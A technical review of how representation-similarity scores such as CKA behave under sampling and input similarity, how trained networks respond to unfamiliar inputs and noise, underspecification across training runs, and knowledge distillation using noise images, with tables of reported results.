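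Debiasing corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show this with two large populations of linear neurons that have independent random weights and receive the same white noise. The two populations arrange the inputs identically, so their true CKA is 1. With only Q neurons recorded from each, debiased CKA is roughly Q/(Q + γ), where γ is the participation ratio of the full population. For 200 neurons and 300-dimensional noise, that is about 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out terms that pair a neuron with itself, just as debiased CKA leaves out terms that pair an input with itself. In this example, their estimator recovers the true value even with few neurons.

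The formula p/(n + p) can therefore describe an error in either direction. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, consider two populations of neurons in which all n inputs are orthogonal to one another. Both populations arrange the inputs identically, so the true CKA is 1, but ordinary CKA calculated from p neurons of each is about p/(n + p). With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the formula gives 0.91, which is too low if the neurons are a sample from such populations and much too high if they make up the whole of two unrelated networks, whose true CKA is zero. The score depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs, so a researcher cannot tell from it which case applies. Researchers can usually read every neuron in an artificial network, so treating the neurons as the whole network is normally appropriate there, but brain recordings are always samples.

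No estimator can remove the bias completely when the neurons are a sample. Xiong and colleagues prove this by comparing a population in which every neuron has the same response pattern with one in which each neuron has that pattern with probability q and a second pattern with probability 1 − q. The true CKA is q/√(2q² − 2q + 1), which is not a polynomial in q. The average value of any estimator based on N neurons is a polynomial in q of degree at most N, so it cannot equal the true CKA over a whole range of q. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator keeps a small bias for a related reason, since CKA divides one estimate by the square root of others.

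Xiong and colleagues also study a distance that compares the same tables as CKA without dividing by their norms. They prove that an unbiased estimator of this distance becomes more precise with more inputs and neurons, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of input space. High-dimensional probes therefore don't prevent precise measurement, but precision does not change which directions the probes emphasise. The white-noise score of 0.95 for networks A and B assumes unlimited inputs and includes every neuron, so it contains no sampling error for debiasing to remove.

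### When the inputs themselves are alike

Structured inputs avoid the near-orthogonality of noise, but some are already similar before they enter either network, and even a random network tends to keep similar inputs close together. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, two linear layers with 200 random neurons each score about 0.67 on 100-dimensional white noise, where γ is 100, and about 0.94 on the structured data with a γ of 12.

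Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with ResNet-18, an image network. They made two random networks by adding different Gaussian noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet. They compared this pair with the original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair. With so few images, the small-sample floor may have raised both scores, but it does not explain why the random pair scored higher than the trained pair, which would be expected to detect similar edges and textures.

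The correction that Cui and colleagues propose is to subtract whatever similarity the inputs already had. Let K₀ be the table of similarities between the raw images and K the table for a layer. They calculate

K′ = K − αK₀, with α = Σ K₀,ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ K₀,ᵢⱼ²,

which is an ordinary regression of the layer's similarities on those of the inputs. K′ is the part that the regression cannot explain. It may have negative eigenvalues, which no table of dot products can have, so they set these to zero and rescale before calculating CKA. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

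In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used 50 pairs of random networks and 50 trained pairs, each consisting of the ImageNet network and a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They made the random networks either by adding large Gaussian noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. They counted a trained pair as detected if its similarity exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval for random pairs. The table gives the share of trained pairs detected in each of the network's eight blocks of layers.

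| Block | Added noise: CKA | Added noise: corrected CKA | Shuffled weights: CKA | Shuffled weights: corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all blocks, the correction raised detection from 24% to 50% against networks with added noise, but only from 41% to 51% against networks with shuffled weights. Most of the gain was in the third and fourth blocks. Neither score detected more than a few pairs in later blocks, perhaps because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes and the deeper layers really differ. Cui and colleagues also suggest that subtracting a multiple of the input similarities may be too simple for deep layers.

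Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of inputs can obscure differences between networks. They made six copies of a trained ResNet-18 with progressively more noise in the weights. A good similarity score should rate each copy as closer to the original than the next, noisier copy, whatever the inputs. Across 19 types of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CKA separated neighbouring copies reliably in only 18% of cases, and the corrected version did so in 29%. When the inputs varied within a single type of image, the figures were 65% and 80%.

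The correction made the most difference in a test with language models. Cui and colleagues gave copies of a multilingual model further training in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then compared each copy with the original on text in its own language. English made up the largest part of the original training data, so they expected more change for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English was −0.23 before the correction, the opposite of what they expected, and 0.72 after it. The Russian model had looked close to the original because both models gave similar representations on Russian text.

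Correcting CKA for input similarity helps much less in predicting how networks behave on unfamiliar images. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether those more similar to the best one also had more similar accuracy on corrupted images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the corrected version. Cui and colleagues also expect the two scores to support similar conclusions when a study uses a single dataset. They note that in some neuroscience studies, the similarity of the inputs is part of what researchers want to measure.

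With a small set of white-noise probes, K₀ is nearly diagonal, so the correction has little structure to remove. Subtracting a multiple of K₀ mostly removes the diagonal, much as debiasing does. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero then makes the diagonal positive again, so unrelated representations still score above zero.

CKA can still distinguish real networks when the inputs are synthetic but structured. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether CKA could identify a network's architecture from its activations. They compared six architectures on 3,200 images of synthetic objects. When the two networks being compared had the same architecture, they usually had different starting weights. The correct architecture had the highest CKA for every target network, although some of the others came close. They measured the margin as the correct architecture's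 score minus the average score of the others, divided by the sum of the two. This margin varied considerably with the type of image.

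## How do trained networks behave on inputs unlike their training data?

Training shapes a network's behaviour much more on inputs like its training data than on other inputs. Experiments on unfamiliar inputs seem to conflict. In some, predictions became more alike as the inputs became less like the training data, while in others, networks that agreed on real images gave unrelated answers to noise.

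### Predictions drift towards a constant

Researchers have often assumed that networks are erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a fixed value instead. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

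c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for the i-th of N training examples, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, c* is the set of class frequencies, so ten equally common classes each get a probability of 0.1. For squared error, c* is the average training label.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of faces, images of skin lesions and Amazon reviews. They then tested them on less familiar inputs, such as corrupted photographs, sketches, images from patients in other countries and reviews by other customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was a transformer. The three losses used were cross-entropy, squared error, and one for networks that predict a number together with a standard deviation.

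A simple classifier, trained to tell test inputs from training inputs, measured how unfamiliar each test set was. An average score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions were to the optimal constant. This trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and types of data. Networks that predict a standard deviation predicted larger values on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant requires, so the outputs were not simply shrinking.

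The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring predictions closer to the constant.

### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that training images produce activations concentrated in a few directions, and that the weights respond mainly to those directions. Activations from rotated or noisy images lie less along those directions, so the weights pass on less of the signal. The loss compounds through the later layers. If each of ten layers passed on 80% as much signal from a noisy image as from a training image, only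 about 11% as much would remain at the end.

The biases then largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant. They saw the same shrinking activations in a larger ImageNet network, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range.

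They proved a version of this for deep ReLU networks with two classes. As these networks get deeper and wider, training makes each weight matrix respond almost only to a single direction. An input produces a small output if, at any layer, its activations have little component in that direction. If the last layer has a bias, the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It approximates the optimal constant if the two classes appear in the same proportions among those examples as in the whole training set.

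Some unfamiliar inputs do not move predictions toward the constant. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, produced larger activations than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurry, but not when they contained impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. As the noise increased, so did the network's activations and the ages it predicted. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Random probes can therefore contain a feature that a network responds to strongly, even if they don't resemble its training data.

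Networks with unbounded outputs can also move ever further from the optimal constant as inputs get further from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The average of x² over that range is 3, which is the optimal constant. At x = 200, the network output about 1,100, while the correct answer was 40,000.

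Rocha and colleagues say the difference arises partly because a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1 and normalisation limits its activations. But a classifier could stay within these limits and still be nearly certain of one class. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Noise images are less extreme than the inputs in that proof, because their pixel values usually stay within the normal range. Kang and colleagues saw the same trends without normalisation, so it is not essential.

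### Agreement without shared computation

If two networks revert to the same constant on noise, they will agree there whether or not they agree on real images. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' results. They measured how far each network's predictions were from the constant, not how well pairs of networks agreed, and they tested mainly on altered or unfamiliar images and text, not pure noise.

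Suppose two networks' outputs, a and b, each have a mean squared distance of ε from the constant c. Because ‖a − b‖² ≤ 2‖a − c‖² + 2‖b − c‖², the mean squared difference between the two networks is at most 4ε. This bound holds even if the networks do different jobs. For example, one could recognise ten digits and the other ten equally common types of clothing. If both give every class a probability near 0.1 on noise, their outputs will be almost identical.

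Reversion can also make similar networks look different. Suppose two hospitals train classifiers to detect the same disease, one on a dataset where 90% of scans are healthy and the other on a dataset where 50% are. The classifiers might agree on nearly every clear scan. But on noise, the first would give "healthy" a probability of about 0.9 and the second about 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.37. That divergence would mostly reflect the difference in class frequencies between the two training sets.

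### Networks that agree on digits and differ on noise

In the first version of their paper, from 2019, Goldt and colleagues trained pairs of two-layer networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, starting each network from its own random weights. They then counted how often the two networks in a pair disagreed, both on digits and on images of independent Gaussian noise.

Goldt and colleagues found that the networks disagreed on digits about as often as each made errors. With two classes, exactly one network is wrong when they disagree. If each network is wrong on 5% of digits and they disagree on 5%, then they share half their errors. On Gaussian noise, the networks disagreed more often, and the disagreement grew with the number of hidden neurons.

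Networks trained on Gaussian noise, with labels from a teacher network with random weights, behaved differently. With enough data and at least as many hidden neurons as the teacher, both students recovered the teacher's function and therefore agreed on all inputs.

To find out which property of MNIST made the difference, Goldt and colleagues built artificial data with what they call the hidden manifold model. Each input starts as a list c of ten random numbers, which give its position on a ten-dimensional manifold. A fixed matrix F stretches this list into a much longer vector, and a nonlinear function f acts on every entry:

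x = f(cF), up to a scaling factor.

The teacher can compute the label from the whole input x or from only the ten hidden numbers. The second case resembles image recognition, where the label depends on what the image shows rather than on every pixel. The table gives the results for networks with enough neurons and data.

| Training inputs | Source of the labels | Agreement on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
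| Gaussian noise | Random teacher | Near perfect |
| Gaussian noise | Teacher trained on MNIST | Near perfect |
| Hidden manifold | Random teacher that receives the whole input | Near perfect |
| Hidden manifold | Random teacher that receives the ten hidden numbers | Falls to about half as width grows |
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Falls as width grows |

Only the combination of structured inputs and labels based on hidden numbers reproduced the MNIST result, so a low-dimensional manifold is not enough by itself to make networks diverge on noise. When a student network could represent the labeling rule exactly, and inputs on the curved manifold gave enough information about that rule, both students learned it.

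Agreement on Gaussian inputs depends on the curvature of the surface containing the training inputs. When Goldt and colleagues left out the nonlinear function f, the training inputs filled only a flat ten-dimensional subspace. Pairs of networks then agreed on only half of the Gaussian inputs, even when the teacher received the whole input. Gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so any part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

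Suppose two neurons each have 784 incoming weights of similar size. Training has made their weights equal in ten directions and left them unrelated in the other 774. Each neuron outputs "odd" if its weighted sum is positive. The neurons agree on every input in the subspace spanned by the ten shared directions. On Gaussian noise, the correlation ρ between their weighted sums is only 10/784, or 0.013. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, or 50.4% here, barely better than chance. If training also pulled unused weights towards zero, as the common technique of weight decay does, the neurons would agree on noise as well, because only the ten shared directions would remain.

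Networks have less freedom to differ from each other when their training inputs vary in every direction, as they do for denoisers, which learn to remove noise from images. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares linear denoisers trained on separate sets of faces. The difference between their outputs depends on the probe's direction and location, but shrinks to zero as the training sets grow.

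Networks trained on noise do not learn to agree on new noise if the labels follow no rule. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels, the same photographs with random labels, and images of random pixels. Within each group, the networks came to agree on their training images. On new photographs, the networks trained with correct labels largely agreed, while those trained with random labels disagreed with growing confidence as training continued. The networks trained on random pixels also disagreed confidently on new random-pixel images.

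### Similar probabilities can give different answers

Kang and colleagues' result is compatible with Goldt and colleagues' because the two teams measured different things. Goldt and colleagues counted their networks' answers, and each answer is the sign of the network's output. If "odd" is +1 and "even" is −1, the optimal constant for squared error is close to zero, since MNIST contains nearly as many odd digits as even ones. Outputs of 0.01 and −0.01 are both near that constant but count as opposite answers, so counting answers does not show whether the outputs moved towards it. Goldt and colleagues' networks may not have reverted to the constant, because they had only two layers and no biases.

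The same thing can happen with ten classes. Suppose that on a noise image, network A gives class 3 a probability of 0.109 and every other class 0.099, while network B gives 0.109 to class 7 and 0.099 to the rest. Their top answers differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.001. If they did this on every noise image, they would never agree by top answer but would agree almost perfectly by KL divergence. If B favoured class 3 instead, they would agree perfectly by both measures. On a photograph, A might give class 3 a probability of 0.91 while B gave 0.91 to class 7, with 0.01 for each remaining class. The KL divergence would then be 4.1, about 4,000 times as large.

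Top answers are more stable when one output in the optimal constant is clearly higher than the rest. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, networks predicted the reward for choosing each of ten classes or abstaining. A correct choice earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The optimal constant is −3.5 points for each class (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining. As noise increased, the networks abstained more often. Two networks trained this way would probably both abstain on very noisy images, so their top answers would match.

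Nearly constant outputs may still contain information about what a network computes. Rank correlation can detect a shared pattern even in very small variations, which may help explain why it worked best in Farmahinifarahani and Lopes's comparisons.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Networks can also disagree on inputs that don't resemble noise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples not used in training). Random choices during training then determine which model results.

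A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Suppose each infected person passes the disease to β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Infections then grow at an early rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early data therefore cannot distinguish the two epidemics, but at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first and 4.5% in the second.

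McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

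McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on artificial sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. The correct answer on such swaps is always "does not follow", and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst copy therefore answered "follows" every time, and it disagreed with the best copy on the 66% of swaps that the best copy got right. Yet every copy scored at least 99% on passive sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer, such as inferring "the tourists supported the authors" from "the authors were supported by the tourists". A probe set of only those sentences would show almost perfect agreement between the same two copies.

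*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these copies by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the copies that handled word order and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

Networks can differ substantially even within one such region. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made small changes to a trained network's weights that barely affected its outputs on a probe set, correcting any drift in the outputs after each step. With 512 photographs of places as the probe set, they changed a vision transformer's weights by only 1.3%, yet its representations became less similar to the original's, as measured by CKA, than an untrained network's were.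 The altered network kept the same top answers on the probe photographs, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. In a separate memory task, an altered network that performed well under normal conditions gradually lost its memory during longer delays.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.9% and the average pair disagreed on 16.0% of images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy fell to 25.9% and disagreement rose to 50.9%. Disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both datasets, so it rose roughly in proportion to the difficulty of the inputs. The average pair still agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet images, though accuracy was only 25.9%, so the two copies must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23% of images.

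Heavily pixelated photographs provide clearer evidence of underspecification. The copies averaged 19.7% accuracy on them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images at best weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Agreement on familiar inputs can still help predict agreement on unfamiliar ones. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites Baek and colleagues, who found cases where agreement on unfamiliar data rose linearly with agreement on familiar data. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes a tool, trained on ImageNet, that predicts how much different models' representations of an image will disagree. Its predictions also worked to varying degrees on other datasets, but noise made them less accurate. The correlation between predicted and measured disagreement fell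 from 0.73 at the lightest of five levels of Gaussian noise to 0.39 at the heaviest.

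## Does a student that copies its teacher on noise also learn the task?

Distillation on noise directly tests whether agreement on random probes carries over to the real task. The student learns to match its teacher on the probes, and the researcher then measures its performance on the real task. Yavuz and colleagues used four vision transformers trained on ImageNet as teachers and gave the student the same architecture. The student learned to reproduce the teachers' representations of each image and of its patches. Only the images changed between runs.

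To score each student, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations of real, labelled photographs. The table gives this classifier's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Images used for distillation | 1,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Fractals | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Dead Leaves | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Gaussian noise optimised on the teachers | 73.3% | 77.3% |
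| Dead Leaves optimised on the teachers | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 72.6% | 83.2% |

The student scored 22.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, but some of that difference may not come from what it learned from noise. The classifier was trained on real labels, and even an untrained network's representations retain some information about an image. Yavuz and colleagues don't report a score for an untrained student.

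### Why more noise does not help

A thousand times as much Gaussian noise raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while the same increase in photographs raised it by 10.6. One reason is that noise images differ from one another only in fine detail. The teachers divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The average of 256 independent pixel values has a sixteenth of the standard deviation of a single value, so every patch of noise has nearly the same average brightness, and a new noise image mostly repeats the earlier ones. Photographs contain bright skies and dark shadows, and a new photograph often shows something that the earlier ones did not.

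Uniform patches also give the student little to learn about attention. An attention layer compares patches with one another to calculate a set of weights, then uses the weights to average information from all the patches. If every patch contributes the same vector v, the result is

w₁v + w₂v + … + wₙv = v,

because the weights add up to 1. The teacher's weights then have no effect on its output, so the student can match that output without learning which patches to relate. Real noise patches do differ slightly, and vision transformers add a signal for each patch's position, so the student still gets some information.

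Yavuz and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the pixels of 10,000 noise images until the patches within each image had dissimilar representations in the teachers. Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 75.2%. But uniform patches can't be the whole explanation, because making entire images dissimilar from one another, with no requirement on patches, raised accuracy to 68.4%. Both methods also use the teachers' gradients to change the pixels, which puts information about the teachers into the images, so they are no longer random probes.

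### Easy tasks and different kinds of noise

Copying a teacher on noise can work well when the images are small and the task is easy. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) copied small convolutional networks using 600,000 images of independent black and white pixels. The probability of a white pixel took ten values, from 1% to 91%. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, except for the layers that randomly switch neurons off during training.

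| Real task | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 88.6% | 10.5% |

These accuracies limit how often student and teacher can agree on real images. If their accuracies are a and b, their agreement must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. The MNIST student therefore agreed with its teacher on at least 95% of digits, while the notMNIST student agreed with its teacher on at most 22% of letters. The notMNIST student assigned the vast majority of letters to a single class.

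In a separate experiment on MNIST, Roberts and colleagues compared types of noise using only 60,000 images and 10 training passes instead of 50. The student reached 11.7% accuracy with uniform noise, 68.8% with Gaussian noise, and 76.6% with black and white noise. The reduced training probably explains part of the low accuracy, since black and white noise had reached 95.9% in the main experiment. Other researchers also got better results with the same types of noise. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports 88.0% on MNIST with Gaussian noise, and *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2021) reports 81.6% with uniform noise. In both cases the student was smaller than its teacher.

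The best noise in Roberts and colleagues' comparison came from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each pixel is black or white, and its value depends on its neighbours. A student trained on this noise reached 98.0% accuracy despite the small budget. Roberts and colleagues attribute the result to the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which real images share. When they varied the strength of the correlation, accuracy on MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST peaked at the same moderate strength.

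Independent pixels rarely form solid shapes. If black and white are equally likely, a given 5-by-5 block of pixels has a one in 33 million chance of being entirely white. If 91% of pixels are white, the chance is about 9%. The main experiment therefore included images with solid areas, which may have helped its students as much as the larger budget did.

### When the teacher gives all noise the same label

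Nayak and colleagues fed uniform noise to a teacher network trained on CIFAR-10, and it assigned 99.94% of the images to a single class. A student that always named that class would match the teacher's top answer on 99.94% of the noise but be right on only 10% of real test photographs. The student they distilled on this noise scored 14.4%.

To correct the imbalance, they selected noise images so that the teacher's predictions covered the classes more evenly. If the teacher assigns 0.03% of the images to a class, collecting 5,000 examples of that class takes about 17 million noise images. They also tried augmentation, which randomly rescales, rotates or flips the images, or adds noise to them, during distillation. The table gives the students' accuracy on real images.

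| Real task | Unbalanced noise | Balanced noise | Unbalanced, augmented | Balanced, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81.6% | 92.9% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 33.5% | 70.2% | 38.4% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 47.5% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 18.2% |

Balancing helped in every case, but augmentation alone helped more on CIFAR-10. Nayak and colleagues argue that augmentation gives the student more examples of rare classes. Augmentation may also help because rescaling and rotating an image can blend neighbouring pixels, which would give the noise some spatial correlation.

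A student can fail to learn the task even when its teacher spreads its labels for noise fairly evenly across classes. Of Roberts and colleagues' four teachers, the notMNIST network labelled noise most evenly, yet its student was the only one that failed completely. That teacher's rarest class received 3,950 of the 600,000 noise images, compared with 198 for the MNIST teacher's rarest class. Imbalance may still explain some of the errors on Fashion-MNIST, where the teacher labelled only 12 noise images as sneakers and the student classified most real shoes as sandals.

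Natural images can be worse than noise if they cover too few classes. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) distilled a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of aircraft, and the student's accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 69.2% for a student distilled on noise. They used entropy to measure how evenly the teacher's answers were spread across the classes, on a scale from 0 (a single class) to 1 (all classes equally), and the aircraft photographs scored 0.12. When they altered the photographs slightly to push them across the boundaries between the teacher's classes, the student's accuracy rose to 88.1%.

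### Did the students match their teachers on the noise?

A student that scores poorly on the task may have matched its teacher on noise, or it may have failed to match the teacher even there. Only the first case shows that agreement on noise does not ensure agreement on the task. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls the first case an identifiability problem, because the distillation data does not determine how the student behaves elsewhere, and the second an optimisation problem.

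Copying can fail even with suitable data. Stanton and colleagues distilled networks into students with the same architecture as their teachers. With enough images of handwritten characters, a small student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of MNIST test digits. The researchers got much lower agreement from a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, even when they added artificial images that resembled the originals. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that agreement with the teacher on test data was always below 100%.

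Roberts, Nayak, Yavuz and their colleagues, and Frank and Davis, all report how their students did on real images, but not how closely the students matched their teachers on the noise. Raikwar and Mishra, whose experiments are described below, also leave this out of their main results. The notMNIST failure could therefore have either cause. Some low scores probably reflect incomplete copying. When Frank and Davis distilled two vision transformers on abstract computer graphics, tripling the training time raised the students' accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

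The successes are easier to interpret than the failures. Roberts and colleagues' MNIST student never saw a digit during training, so it must have learned to recognise digits from the teacher's responses to noise. To interpret the failures, researchers would need to measure how often student and teacher agree on fresh noise images, and correct for chance.

### Restoring familiar activations

Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, greatly improved distillation on Gaussian noise by changing how the teacher processed it. Their method relies on batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each neuron's activation h:

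output = γ · (h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned in training. During training, the network calculates μ and σ² from the current batch of images. Afterwards it normally uses stored averages from the training data, which may differ from the mean and variance for noise.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on photographs, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on noise, and let γ be 1 and β be 0. Normalising with the stored photograph statistics gives the noise activations a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A ReLU then sets practically all of them to zero, so the student learns nothing about what this neuron does. If the network instead uses the mean and variance of the noise batch, the activations have a mean of 0 and a standard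 deviation of 1, and roughly half of them pass through the ReLU.

Raikwar and Mishra saw this in a CIFAR-10 network. When it processed noise with the stored statistics, most neurons in a late layer had average activations near zero. This resembles the loss of signal that Kang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar images. Using the noise batch's own statistics made the distribution of these averages similar to that for photographs, and the students improved greatly.

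| Real task | Teacher's accuracy | Student, stored statistics | Student, noise statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 13.2% | 87.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.5% | 45.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 1.2% | 65.7% |
| Food101 (photographs of food) | 73.4% | 0.9% | 54.2% |

Raikwar and Mishra's derivation treats the normalised activations for noise and photographs as having the same distribution. Normalisation only guarantees that each neuron has the same mean and variance for both, and the two kinds of input may still make different groups of neurons fire together. Even so, the results show that independent Gaussian pixels can carry enough information to teach a fairly difficult task, provided the teacher's neurons respond to them.

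The student's accuracy on photographs is close to guessing because it also uses batch normalisation, and its stored statistics describe noise. Raikwar and Mishra get round this by calculating new statistics from each large batch of test photographs, or by first passing some test photographs through the student to reset the stored values, using 320 in one experiment. The photographs need no labels, but someone who has only noise cannot use either method.

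Distillation also requires large batches of noise, and the method does not work on networks without batch normalisation. It does not easily transfer to Yavuz and colleagues' vision transformers, which normalise each input separately. Changing the batch normalisation statistics also changes the teacher's function, so the student learns to agree on noise with an altered teacher, which may answer differently from the one in normal use. A high score therefore doesn't show that ordinary output agreement on noise would have predicted success.

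A small amount of real data improves a student trained on noise. After further training on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the student's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.8%. A student trained only on that 1% reached 35.5%.

### Structure, difficulty and architecture

Frank and Davis compared several kinds of images across six tasks, using the same teacher and student architectures. Their noise had the same average colour and variation as the original dataset. They selected artificial images to balance the teacher's answers, and applied strong augmentation. The "shaders" in the table are abstract patterns generated by short graphics programs, with more varied textures than Dead Leaves.

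| Real task | Original images | Shaders | Dead Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 22.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.1% | 56.9% | 28.0% | 5.4% |
| Pet breeds | 86.8% | 72.6% | 42.2% | 3.4% |
| Aircraft models | 89.6% | 69.2% | 40.7% | 1.1% |

Noise did worst on tasks with many classes or very similar ones, and it was no better than guessing on aircraft models. Dead Leaves nearly matched the original images on the two easiest tasks but fell far behind on the others. With the shaders, removing all augmentation, including the blending of pairs of images, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to 31.8%. The student therefore needed variety as well as structure in the original patterns.

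*The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021) separated the effect of image structure from that of augmentation. Each student was trained on many crops of a single large image, with the same augmentations for every image. Students trained on crops of a noise image reached 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on CIFAR-100. Those trained on crops of a picture of animals, which had little more than half as many pixels, reached 93.3% and 66.1%. A Hubble space telescope picture, mostly empty space, gave results in between. Since the augmentations were the same, the difference must come from the content of the images.

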